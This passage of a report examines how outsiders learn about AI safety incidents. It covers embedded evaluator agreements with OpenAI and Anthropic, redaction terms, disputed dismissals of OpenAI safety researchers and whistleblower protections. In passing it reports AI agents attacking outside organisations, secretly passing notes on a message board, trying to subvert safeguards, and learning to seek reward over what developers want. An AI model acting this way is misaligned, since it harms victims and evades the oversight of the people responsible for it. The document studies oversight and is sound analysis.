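Outsiders who want more incident reports could therefore ask companies to keep complete logs, search them for specified kinds of behaviour, and tell affected organisations as soon as they confirm a case. A reporting deadline would help most if it ran from when any team first noticed the problem. OpenAI would have met a very short deadline counted from 20 July, but missed it by weeks if it were counted from late May.

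### What two cases can't show

Both cases are known because the companies eventually disclosed them, so they can't show how often companies find an incident and say nothing. They also come from two of the most closely watched AI developers, in the same few months. A smaller company with no journalists asking questions might behave differently, and so might these two in a quieter year.

The cases also don't show which causes of disclosure would have been enough alone. OpenAI faced a victim with evidence, public criticism and legal risk, while Anthropic had its rival's example and its own stated commitment to safety. Nearly all these incidents happened in training, testing or internal use, where the company controls the model and keeps the logs. Harm to ordinary users raises harder questions of privacy and liability, and a company may be slower to disclose it voluntarily.

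To estimate how many incidents go unreported, researchers would need a count that doesn't depend on the companies. One way to start, suggested by the RubyGems investigation, is to trace unexplained attacks from the victims' records, then check how many the responsible company had already disclosed.

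## What do invited evaluators learn, and what may they publish?

Victims of an attack can sometimes prove from their own records what an AI agent did to them, but those records don't show how the company trained the agent or whether its monitors work. To learn this, outsiders usually need an invitation from the company, and invitations come with conditions.

### What each side gets

Someone who tests a released model from outside can do little more than send it requests and read the answers. An invited evaluator may also get checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers). Some also see monitoring records and talk to staff. In return for access, invited evaluators agree to keep much of what they learn confidential. The company usually gets a redaction right, a contractual power to remove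 material from their report before they publish.

The company hopes that inviting evaluators will make it more credible. Customers and officials can't check its claim that its monitoring works, just as they couldn't check the claim of Grossman's doctor to be the best in the world. An evaluator who has seen the monitoring records can check it for them, but readers will believe a favourable report only if they think the evaluator would have published an unfavourable one. So publication conditions that protect the company also make a favourable report worth less to it.

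Companies have used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's programme back to GPT-4 and lists what outsiders looked for in GPT-5, including deception, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory work.

Until recently, evaluators did much of this testing on the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that the trouble behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught it by testing a finished model. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it to the public. And the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, such as whether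 its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo concluded that evaluators need to work inside the company as "embedded evaluators", with the same access as its employees.

### The promises of September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI later said they should have "editorial independence".

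NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that the promises came after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. Public alarm is therefore a likely cause of Anthropic's offer. OpenAI had another reason, since refusing what its main rival had just offered would have looked bad.

Two other ways of arranging outside checks were under discussion. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. OpenAI was also backing a proposed law, the FRONTIER Act. But evaluators had no agreed standards or legislation to rely on that autumn,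 so they had to negotiate their rights with each company.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the conditions they thought the companies should meet. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley. They set out five conditions:

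1. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control what they write, and their pay should never depend on what they find.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions should have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding.
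5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) presents the letter as a reply to Amodei and Altman. The letter was also a starting position for negotiations. One signatory, Jacob Steinhardt, runs Transluce, a nonprofit that reached an agreement with OpenAI two months later.

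The signatories accepted that companies could redact some material, as long as the process had a time limit and protected only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Intellectual property is a large exception. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and laboratories told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, a description of how a company trains a model to behave well could be both a trade secret and the main evidence that the training works.

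### The October argument over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private than in public. Until at least 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to Stan.

The companies worried most that an evaluator who had worked inside one laboratory could carry its secrets to another. Both companies were heading for stock market listings that might value them at more than a trillion dollars. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to forbid evaluators to work inside two laboratories at the same time. That ban would hurt safety, because an evaluator who has seen only one company's monitoring can't easily tell whether it is unusually weak.

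Neither company accepted this account in full. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, it usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

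Anthropic's approach is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because a company that can approve a report has editorial control over it. Anthropic's stated reason has some merit, since a newcomer can easily misread a complicated system, but a company can correct errors by commenting on a draft, without the power to block it. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some laboratories, that Stan says lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If he is right, some companies can accept less restrictive terms.

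### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert their own safety training or the systems that control them.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR will see checkpoints and monitoring records from the run and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also made a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again.

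Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and other misbehaviour in its models. Transluce explains its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience.

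The table compares the Apollo and Transluce terms with what the September letter asked for. A dash marks a point that is unclear.

| | September letter | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | — | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Same as highly privileged employees | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
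| Payment | None that depends on findings | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Temporary, for a few listed reasons | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Talking to employees | Candid and one-to-one | Freely only with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must confirm what they say, unless Apollo can establish it another way | — |
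| Unreleased models | Same access as senior staff | Access to some | Access to at least one, but no published results |
| Appeals | Direct contact with the board | — | To OpenAI's executives, then to a board committee |
| Right to describe restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes, including requests that OpenAI refused |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

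The rule on unreleased models is probably the most restrictive. If Transluce had tested the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it couldn't have published any of its results. The public would have to rely on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee can act on them, but it is part of the organisation it is supposed to oversee.

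Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale and helped uncover the RubyGems attack, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought these were serious gaps because employees "tell you what you're missing". Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so an employee worried about management is unlikely to raise it that way.

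OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they learned informally.

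OpenAI said the programme fulfilled the White House Accord, under which it had also made commitments. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, and suspects it is retreating from that pledge. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to choose any, which seems fair. By November the companies had conceded more than they had wanted to in early October, but much less than their leaders had offered in September.

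### Why evaluators want to describe their own limits

Apollo calls the right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. This right determines what readers can conclude from a report that leaves something out.

Milgrom's salesman had to disclose everything only when the buyer could tell that an item was missing. The same condition applies to redactions. Suppose that one in five of an evaluator's conversations with employees reveals a serious problem. The company refuses to confirm three quarters of these problems because they are embarrassing, and a tenth of the harmless remarks because they touch on real secrets. For every 100 conversations, it then refuses to confirm 15 serious problems and 8 harmless remarks.

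Readers can distinguish the company's refusal from a conversation that never took place only if the evaluator can mention the refusal. They can then work out that about 65% of refusals hide a serious problem. This gives the company less to gain from refusing, since readers will often assume it is hiding one.

A company could weaken this effect by refusing more often. If it declines to confirm half of the harmless remarks, 40 of its refusals concern harmless remarks and still only 15 concern serious problems. Only about 27% of refusals then hide anything serious, hardly more than the 20% a reader would have assumed anyway. So evaluators who win the right to report redactions also need narrow grounds for redaction, or the reports will contain so many redactions that readers can infer little from any of them.

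OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. That helps, but most unfavourable findings also contain something confidential, and OpenAI doesn't have to prove why it removed one. Transluce's arrangement provides a partial check, because board members can compare the full report with the published one.

The right also covers only the gaps an evaluator knows about. Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI turned down, but not the documents it never knew to ask for. This is another reason to let evaluators talk freely to employees, who know what exists.

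### Apollo's complaint

Apollo used this right within three weeks. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company intended to give. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

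OpenAI's announcement gives some support to each side. It divided Apollo's work into two stages, so Chen can reasonably say that more access was to come later. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to public and unreleased models, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and researchers who could explain them, which is more than one part of one model's training.

The scope matters because OpenAI wanted Apollo to assess four claims:

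- Training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards.
- Models don't do so even under demanding tests.
- They haven't tried to do so during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Records from one part of one model's training bear mainly on the first claim, and only for that model. A single clear case of subversion in them would prove that something went wrong, but they couldn't show that nothing went wrong elsewhere. Researchers at Nightingale made a similar criticism, saying the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo itself had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

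The talks were still going on in early December, so OpenAI may yet widen the access. If it does, Meinke's complaint may well be why, because it was public, specific and about a decision OpenAI was still making. Otherwise, Apollo can still publish a report that explains which of the four claims it couldn't assess. Without the right to describe restrictions, Apollo would have had to choose between publishing a misleading report and publishing nothing.

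### What cooperation has produced so far

None of the November agreements has produced a published report yet, but earlier cooperation has.

The most revealing example is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

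METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Reading only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore give the wrong impression. A risk that is low only because models have limited abilities will not stay low as they improve, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July.

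METR changed its view on an important point after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. The examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which no outsider could have discovered from published documents. The public still doesn't know what the examples were or how much weaker the monitoring is, but it knows that the published report gave too favourable a picture. Anthropic could have good security reasons for withholding examples of how its monitoring fails, so the public may have learned about as much as it safely could.

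Outsiders learned more about Anthropic from the review, but there isn't yet much sign that it improved Anthropic's practices. Anthropic suspended live internet access for internal evaluations 11 days before the review, after its own investigation, and no later change in its monitoring is clearly traceable to METR.

METR's relationship with Anthropic apparently continued after the October review. On 5 November METR published another assessment of the company, on how much its use of AI was speeding up its own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people called for new regulation. Work on it was probably under way before the October review came out, so it is only weak evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism.

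METR had tried a broader kind of review earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report. It needed each company's approval to include that company's non-public information in the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, whether or not anyone has just released a model, which means the reviews aren't limited to finished products.

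Joint research can also produce findings that are unwelcome to the company. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward. This suggests that reinforcement learning, which OpenAI relies on heavily, can teach a model to please whatever scores it. Researchers without access to the intermediate versions couldn't have run the experiment.

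In all of these cases, the company agreed to let the work be published. Nobody outside the companies knows how many evaluations ended only in a private report, or how many proposed evaluations were turned down.

### Can an invited evaluator stay independent?

Critics of cooperation fear capture, in which an overseer loses its independence through money, access, careers or friendship. This can happen even if every evaluator is honest. Evaluators differ in how much evidence they need before they call a model safe, so if companies tend to invite those who need less, published verdicts will be more favourable than expert opinion as a whole.

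The companies choose their evaluators. OpenAI picked its four organisations and approves the individuals that Transluce sends. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty and, The Next Web reported, acknowledged in the announcement that this isn't how it should work. Accenture and Anthropic also have a large commercial partnership, announced in December 2025. The signatories of the September letter had asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

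Wanting future access gives evaluators another reason to be lenient. An organisation that specialises in testing unreleased models can do little of its work without invitations, and it may not be invited back after a harsh report. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that worries about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting decisions. Evaluators who take no payment have this problem too, because the access itself is valuable to them.

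Evaluators and AI companies also have personal and financial ties. AI safety is a small field, and people move between its nonprofits and the companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, where his colleague Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter the two wrote with Wang after OpenAI dismissed all three, mentions both roles. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic.

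Some critics expect the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that people have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. An evaluator from that background might be too ready to find danger. Both criticisms could be partly right, since someone can overestimate AI's long-term danger and still go easy on a company that employs their friends.

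Evaluators have several replies. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Using several evaluators should also make it harder for any one of them to be too lenient. But OpenAI has given each of the four a different task, so readers will rarely have two verdicts on the same question to compare.

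Evaluators can best answer the charge that they are captured by pointing to what they have published. METR said publicly that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate, and Apollo criticised OpenAI in public while still negotiating with it. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have done either. But METR and Apollo are well known, and other laboratories would probably still invite them, so they can risk offending a company. A new firm with one client is in a weaker position. Anthropic's wish to approve newcomers' reports is worrying because it would give the company the most control over the evaluators least able to resist it.

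Evaluators have also written a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum says early adopters include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If evaluators all describe their conditions in the same way, readers can compare them, and companies will find it harder to hide unusually poor terms.

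AEF-1 has gaps, and its supporters concede some of them. The September letter cites it as one example of suitable terms, but calls for such conditions to be codified and enforced and warns that far more work is necessary. A company that refuses to follow the standard loses only reputation. Documenting a restriction also doesn't remove it. Transluce can disclose that it may not publish results on OpenAI's unreleased models, but readers still won't learn those results.

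The standard also does little about who gets invited. A government could choose the evaluators, or a fund that no single company controls could pay them, and either would weaken the link between a lenient report and the next job. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that officials lack the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. It argues that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. That argument gives Apollo some leverage in its dispute, because an Apollo report listing everything it couldn't assess would help lawmakers who want to make access compulsory.

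## What happens when employees take safety findings outside?

Employees can tell outsiders which tests a company ran but left out of its system card, whether a monitor works as the company describes it, and when someone first noticed a problem. For example, an OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in late May 2026, when no outsider is known to have had a reason to ask about it.

Some employees also see how managers shape research before it is published. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of highly advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

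Most employees of a large company see only part of its work. An engineer may not know that another team has already fixed a fault, so one insider's alarm is fairly weak evidence that a model is dangerous. It is much better evidence that a particular test or record exists, and knowing that may be enough for a regulator or journalist to start asking for it.

### Four ways out of the company

An employee can talk to an evaluator with the company's permission, report to a public authority, warn the public openly, or leak. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats these very differently.

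| Route | Example | Position under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised contact with an evaluator | Answering METR's questions about the Hugging Face attack | No specific protection; depends on what OpenAI authorised |
| Report to a public authority | Calling the California attorney general's hotline | No need to tell OpenAI; protection from retaliation for good-faith reports |
| Public warning | Signing an open letter about AI risk | Depends largely on whether it reveals confidential information |
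| Leak | Giving internal documents to a journalist | Misconduct |

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Employees can sign such a letter without revealing secret documents, but outsiders don't learn any new test results from it.

Under OpenAI's policy, an employee can take evidence that a model is dangerous to the attorney general without telling anyone at the company, but needs permission to show it to METR, which is probably better equipped to understand it. OpenAI and the employee may later disagree about what the permission covered.

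### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

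A week later they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each added a short statement, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.

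Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three also denied telling The Information about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, its newest model.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also gave reporters a memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns.

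The three people's jobs, their departure and the public statements are well documented, but the conduct behind the dismissals is not. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information anyone mishandled, and METR declined to comment.

The two accounts overlap more than they first seem to. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. "Beyond" implies this work was part of the complaint, which fits what Korbak says he heard. Korbak could have shared something he shouldn't have, or OpenAI could have objected to conversations his job required. An independent person with access to the investigation file could probably tell which.

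Earlier departures from OpenAI have led to similar disputes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company's main stated reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, but that he was dismissed rather than warned because of a memo he had written about poor security. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Three disputed cases are a reason for suspicion but don't establish retaliation. People who raise concerns can also break rules, and their dismissals get far more coverage than most.

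The researchers said OpenAI's treatment of them had made colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders can't measure that fear, and the researchers have an interest in making the claim. But it is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules will find it safest to talk less.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was among the evaluators that reached agreements with OpenAI in November. It is unclear whether the dismissals influenced the rule that Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved staff, since OpenAI was already seeking tight control over evaluators. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on the dismissals.

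### What counts as a protected report

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, points out in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable. Employees therefore depend mainly on statutes, but most of these protect people who report that someone broke the law, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

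California's SB 53 goes somewhat further by protecting employees who report that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The law is aimed at employees responsible for critical safety risks, although AIWI thinks OpenAI's policy extends its anonymous channel to everyone.

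If someone on the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May had reported it to the attorney general, they would have had trouble relying on the danger rule, because agents passing each other notes don't look like a billion-dollar disaster. Reporting that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework would have been safer, but only if the framework contained a promise precise enough to break. Employees can therefore safely report less when a framework is vague.

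The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law, including contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, if the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a secure tool that the EU set up in late 2025 for reporting concerns about AI companies.

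The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. This standard already protects government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee can use it. Under the bill, AI employees would only need to reasonably believe that the danger exists, and companies couldn't use a contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

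In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposals were still pending in August. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override covered SB 53's employee protections, employees would lose them for that period unless Congress replaced them.

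None of these protections is designed for conversations with a private evaluator. They would let an employee in Korbak's position report to the government, but the employee would still need the company's permission to speak to METR.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI employees asked for broader protection in June 2024, shortly after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. Thirteen people signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. About half signed anonymously, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The signatories included Kokotajlo, who had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms. They asked AI companies to:

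- stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had begun dropping its exit terms before the letter, so the letter didn't cause that change. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements the following month, but either the letter or the scandal could have led to that.

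OpenAI's current policy partly meets the second request. Employees can report anonymously to its compliance team and may go to a regulator. But the compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's safety committee, and the policy provides no independent organisation to receive such concerns.

The last request was the boldest because it would protect some leaks. OpenAI hasn't accepted it and still lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. European law comes closer to granting it, since it protects some public disclosures after official channels have failed.

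### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

Employees can hardly rely on a reporting system if they don't know its rules. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had already done so, in October 2024. The initiative also wanted companies to publish figures on how many reports they received, what they did about them and what happened to the people who made them.

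In December 2025 Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. It kept its rules on other kinds of misconduct private. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one. Later that month, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't published theirs.

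AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with acting without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is generous, because SB 53, which has new rules on how large developers handle employees' reports, was due to take effect two weeks later. The EU's code of practice also lists publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes. The campaign may well have helped, since it had made a clear demand and Anthropic met part of it within five months, but the law explains the timing at least as well.

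The evidence on OpenAI's revision is similarly mixed. AIWI had sent the company a critique of the old policy, and judged that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. The new policy gave safety concerns their own category and promised to acknowledge them within two business days. But OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the critique. It also published the new policy 11 days after SB 53 took effect, and the policy refers to that law.

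AIWI found that the revised policy still omitted some of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates for the person who made the report and a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice, but an employee can't tell from the policy.

Some companies resisted. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said one sent the organization a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

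### How outsiders can help

Outsiders can probably help an employee most by offering a lawyer before the employee has told anyone about the finding. Reporting to a manager first can leave an employee with less protection, even though it may seem more cautious. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protections for people who report financial wrongdoing don't cover those who report only inside their company.

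AIWI cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards to people who report financial misconduct. About 75% of award recipients had first raised the matter internally, but internal reporters accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. Award recipients aren't typical of everyone who reports, because awards go only to successful cases. If they were typical, people who went to their employer first would suffer retaliation about six times as often as people who went straight to the regulator. Someone who goes straight to the regulator may also escape retaliation because the employer never learns who it was. Still, the gap is large enough to justify getting advice before reporting.

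AIWI offers employees grants towards their legal defence and puts them in touch with lawyers who work for free. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Employees can use it to check whether they have understood a test result correctly before risking their careers to report it.

Secure channels help only if employees know about them and trust them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls on companies to publish their policies, reports that many of the insiders AIWI interviewed didn't know or understand their employer's system. One expected subtle consequences for using it, rather than dismissal. Another said managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. People who agree to speak to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful, but a company could use an anonymous survey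 to check how common such distrust is among its staff.

Public support can make retaliation more damaging for a company, as it did when OpenAI gave up its exit terms. Support is less effective when the company says it dismissed someone for misconduct and supporters can't check the claim. They can reasonably demand an independent review, but they risk being wrong if they declare the employee innocent.

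### What it costs

The employee usually suffers the most. Someone who loses a job at a leading AI company may also lose valuable shares, and few other employers do the same work. Even an employee who wins a retaliation case may spend years on it.

Leaks can also harm people other than the employee responsible. A company that fears leaks may tell each team only what it needs to know. That would make it harder to piece together warning signs, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. A leak about one danger could therefore make the company slower to recognise the next.

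Evaluators can lose a company's trust as well. If the company suspects that its staff pass secrets to an evaluator, it may supervise their conversations or invite someone less inquisitive. Evaluators and employees therefore have reason to keep records of what the company authorised, which would protect both of them if it later complained.

Some information should stay private. Internal records can contain users' conversations, or enough detail about a safeguard to help someone get past it. A report to a regulator exposes much less than a leak to the press, if the regulator has good security.

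### How often do reports lead to change?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many safety concerns staff raise or how many lead to a change, because no developer is known to publish regular figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it assessed a zero for regularly measuring the outcomes of reports and cases of retaliation. Most of their policies were private, so some companies may have measured more than the institute could see. Anthropic promised monitoring and reviews in its December 2025 policy and has informally shared some information about how staff use its reporting system, but it hasn't committed to publishing regular figures.

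The clearest public success is the end of OpenAI's restrictive exit terms, which reporters could expose because former employees were willing to talk. That changed employees' rights, but it is much harder to find a case in which an employee took a specific safety finding outside and the company then fixed the fault. Such cases may exist, since a regulator can keep a report confidential and a company can fix a problem without mentioning who raised it. Famous cases are a poor guide to the success rate because successes can stay hidden in these ways, and because employees have no reason to go to the press if the company quietly fixes the problem.

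AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Reporting may have helped them catch problems early, or well-run companies may have had both more reports and fewer problems. Because the study covered internal reports, it doesn't measure what happens when someone takes a finding outside.

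AI companies could publish basic figures on safety reports from employees without revealing secrets. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The most informative figures for AI would be how many safety reports led to a change, how long each change took, and how many of the people who reported had left the company a year later. A company with few reports might have to combine several years of figures to avoid identifying anyone.

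## Can outsiders persuade researchers to withhold a dangerous result?

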